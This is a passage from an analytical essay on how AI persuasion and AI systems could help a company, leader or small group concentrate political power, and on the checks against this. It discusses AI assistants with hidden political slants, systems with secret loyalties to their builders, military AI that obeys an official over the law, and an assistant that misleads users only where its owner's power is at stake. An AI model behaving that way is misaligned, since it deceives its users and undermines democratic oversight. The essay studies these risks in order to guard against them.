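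That version depends on control of nominations, which American parties have largely given to primary voters. A biased system would have to persuade those voters or discourage outsiders from running. Primary voters are easier to sway than general-election voters, but an outsider could also sway them with a cheap chatbot.

### A supplier that tilts many contests at once

| Step | Role of persuasion | Evidence |
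|---|---|---|
| Millions of people adopt an assistant because it is useful | Incidental | Already happening |
| The company gives it a political slant | Incidental | Existing chatbots have produced political propaganda or refused political questions |
| The slant changes votes or opinions | Necessary | Open advocacy works in experiments, but the long-term effect of a hidden slant is unknown |
| Nobody exposes the slant in time | Helpful | Testers can detect uneven refusals more easily than weaker arguments |
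| Friendly officials protect the company | Helpful | AI donors already spend heavily on elections |

Jackson and Woolley give two examples of political content in chatbots. Elon Musk's Grok answered unrelated questions with conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Both show that a chatbot can give millions of people a distorted answer, but they are poor examples of secret influence because the behavior was crude enough for reporters to notice. An assistant that merely mentioned one party's successes first would attract less attention.

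A supplier's slant would also act on every district at once, so the supplier wouldn't have to predict which seats will be close. A campaign that predicts wrongly wastes its effort. If the slant moved each margin by half a point, it would change the winner only in races closer than that, and every change would favor the same party.

An AI company head who wins a few extra seats for an ally is still far from ruling. Torges puts the routes led by the head of an AI company at only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. An alliance between the company and the government removes that obstacle. Torges's two largest routes to extreme concentration of power are a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. The alliance would give a persuasion campaign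 both the company's audience and the government's power to block investigations and keep rival assistants out.

### A leader who persuades officials, judges or soldiers

| Step | Role of persuasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The leader gets access to the people who could block a decision | Incidental | Leaders already have access to many of them |
| Enough of them agree to go along | Necessary, unless the leader can pay, threaten or replace them | The experiments on AI persuasion tested the public, not officials |
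| The decision stands after they have second thoughts | Incidental | Rulings and votes usually remain in force until someone reverses them |

Suppose a president wants to postpone an election and the country's highest court opposes it by five votes to four. The president needs to persuade only one judge in the majority, and the effect needs to last only until the ruling. The two main limits on electoral persuasion, the difficulty of getting voters to engage and the fading of the effect over time, therefore offer much less protection here.

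Small gains in persuasion can also compound when several institutions must agree. In an invented example, if a court, an election commission and the army command each had an independent 30% chance of going along, the chance that all three would do so is 2.7%. Raising each chance to 40% would raise the joint chance to 6.4%. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, because officials watch one another, and one public refusal could encourage others to refuse.

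Hadshar imagines AI working intensively to win over each member of Congress individually, partly by trading favors such as money and superhuman help with re-election. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that most persuasion works by showing people that an action really is in their interests, and that AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides. Without AI, a legislator who wants a factory in the district and a leader who wants emergency powers might never find a deal. Their agreement also need not fade as a changed opinion can, because the legislator still wants the factory.

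Officials are harder to persuade for other reasons too. They know more than most voters, have advisers, and expect lobbyists to mislead them. They may also face prison if they back an illegal order that fails. The finding that AI was more persuasive than debaters in conversations about British policy is weak evidence that it could persuade a judge to end free elections.

Soldiers may change sides without changing their opinions. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, includes in persuasion any attempt to change what people expect others to do, such as convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. If each believes it, it becomes true. Suppose, with invented values, that joining a successful coup is worth 1 to an officer, joining a failed one costs 4, and refusing to join a successful one costs 2. If p is the officer's estimate of the chance of success,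 joining is better when

p − 4(1 − p) > −2p, or p > 4/7.

An officer who thinks a coup has a 50% chance of succeeding stays loyal. Convincing that officer that another regiment has joined, and so raising the estimate to 60%, is enough to reverse the decision, even if the officer despises the leader. Defenders can lower the estimate again by credibly announcing that the regiment has refused. The outcome depends on whether officers can check with one another through channels the plotters don't control.

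### A takeover by force or economic control

| Step | Role of persuasion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A small group controls AI that does most work or runs most weapons | Incidental | A forecast, not yet observed |
| The state no longer needs most citizens' labor or taxes | Incidental | Also a forecast |
| The group takes over the government | Helpful | Small forces have won coups by persuading others not to intervene |
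| The public doesn't resist | Helpful | Propaganda has helped dictatorships but has also repelled some people |

A coup normally needs many soldiers, any of whom can refuse. Hadshar describes three ways to reduce the number of people a plotter has to convince: military AI that obeys an official instead of the law, systems with a secret loyalty to whoever built them, and hacking that disables or takes over many systems at once. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies at present.

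In the economic scenario, the government comes to depend less on its citizens. Governments have reason to look after people because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax, and angry ones may rebel. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. If AI companies came to provide most of the state's revenue, the government would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Voters could still punish it, but Hadshar suggests that very fast change could make elections too infrequent to have much influence.

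Persuasion probably matters more before such a takeover than after it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would bring them still more wealth. As long as people can strike or vote for limits on automation, a company has to win them over or at least keep them divided, as in the formal model of elites. Once machines do the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force. Propaganda might then make the regime cheaper to run, but the regime wouldn't need it to survive.

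### If future AI is far more persuasive

All the persuasion experiments tested conversations that lasted minutes. An assistant that people consult every day for years and trust more than their friends could influence them in ways no past campaign could. Hadshar accepts that current technology isn't the main worry. If AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview, Hadshar would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

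Linch distinguishes ordinary, professional and peak human persuasion, and gives Bill Clinton's political conversations and Zhou Enlai's diplomacy as examples of peak persuasion. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than them in several important ways, but wouldn't need to be able to hypnotize people. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and inventing new ideologies, neither of which can be tested in a 14-minute chat about British policy. Linch estimates that, as of mid-2026, AI is between professional and peak human ability in laboratory conversations, but only between ordinary and professional ability outside the lab.

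The main reason for doubt is that the persuasive effects found in laboratory studies haven't clearly appeared in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Linch agrees that the real world has mostly not changed, and adds that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other white-collar work and more slowly than software engineering. This counts against dramatic claims about current systems but is weaker evidence about future ones, and both observations could miss a slow, hidden slant in an assistant.

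Decay, competition and limited attention could restrain even a much better persuader, as they restrain campaigns today. A trusted daily assistant weakens all three restraints. It already has the user's attention, and it can renew an effect before it fades. In the experiments on policy opinions, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, which corresponds to losing roughly 3% a day if the decay is steady. Suppose a slant shifts a candidate's support among users by a tenth of a point each day. If the daily shifts add up, the total levels off where the daily loss equals the daily gain:

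0.1 / 0.03 ≈ 3.3 points.

Nobody would notice a shift of a tenth of a point. But adding up such shifts means assuming that the hundredth slanted answer works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. Users would also hear from friends, journalists and other assistants. Competition offers the least protection when one company is far ahead, several suppliers share an interest, or a government decides which assistants people may use.

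A group that uses AI to persuade people must also keep their trust, which is harder than winning it. When Qureshi asked why people wouldn't distrust what AI told them about the powerful, Hadshar replied that people believe much of what they read on the internet, and that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. Hadshar also acknowledged that if the systems became bad enough, people might stop using them, which would prevent some of the worst outcomes. The dangerous case is an assistant that gives reliable answers about medicine, work and travel and misleads users only where its owner's power is at stake.

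Hadshar worries about judges and journalists as well as voters. If a supreme court used AI to sort its evidence, or reporters used it to decide which documents to read, a slant in the AI could influence decisions without anyone in the court or newsroom intending it. The fading of persuasive effects over time offers little protection here, because people consult the AI as they make the decision, and one ruling can be enough to help a group keep power.

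Even superhuman persuasion may not be decisive. Hadshar concedes that the limit on how persuasive AI can become may be low. Binder's argument implies that AI can most easily persuade people to do what benefits them, and most people gain nothing from losing their vote. Persuasion works better on the few officials whom a leader can reward. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. A group that owned automated researchers first might gain enough wealth or military power to need little persuasion.

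### Checks and whom they favor

**Rival suppliers** limit a company's ability to influence the outcome of many contests, and blocking mergers helps keep those rivals independent. But the government decides which mergers to block, so it could approve a merger for a company whose assistant gives answers that favor the government.

**Open models** help campaigns that suppliers have refused, and they also give courts, legislators and newsrooms a second opinion from a model that no supplier can secretly change after they have downloaded it. A model a few months behind the best may be good enough for a newspaper checking a budget, but the gap could matter to a legislature facing a president with much better AI. Hadshar therefore suggests giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, access to the most capable systems when it isn't safe to release them to everyone.

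Disclosure looks more useful if people learn whose interests an AI serves, not only that they are talking to an AI. For assistants that claim to be neutral, companies could publish the instructions that govern political answers and let auditors test for secret loyalties. A law that covered campaigns but exempted government "information" would favor incumbents, who could persuade voters through official messages like the letters Hungary's prime minister sent. Audits may also have a drawback. Hadshar suggests that a company might build in a secret loyalty so that it could disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and an audit that removed the loyalty would also remove that check.

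**Rules on political neutrality** target slant directly, but someone has to define neutral. If an assistant gave parties attention in proportion to their last vote, it would favor the parties that did well in the previous election. If it refused to discuss candidates at all, newcomers would lose more than incumbents, whom voters already know. Jackson and Woolley warn that even AI companies without strong political motives are exposed to political pressure. A regulator full of the government's allies could apply that pressure in the name of balance. A rule requiring the same quality of help for each side's requests would be easier for outsiders to test than a general duty to be fair.

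**Independent election bodies** protect the running of elections, where a temporary advantage most easily becomes entrenched, because they can refuse to delay a vote or falsify a count. They can't stop a government from persuading voters, and their independence depends on who appoints them. A ruling party can weaken that independence if it is able to give its allies long terms, as Fidesz did.

None of these checks would stop a takeover that relied on AI systems loyal to its leaders. To prevent one, 80,000 Hours recommends building military AI that refuses to attack civilians or take part in coups, and requiring several independent people to authorize extreme actions. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company, but Hadshar notes that it could make it easier for officials to carry one out. Requiring approval from people who answer to different institutions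 would reduce that danger, because a president who controlled the regulator would still need the approval of people outside it.
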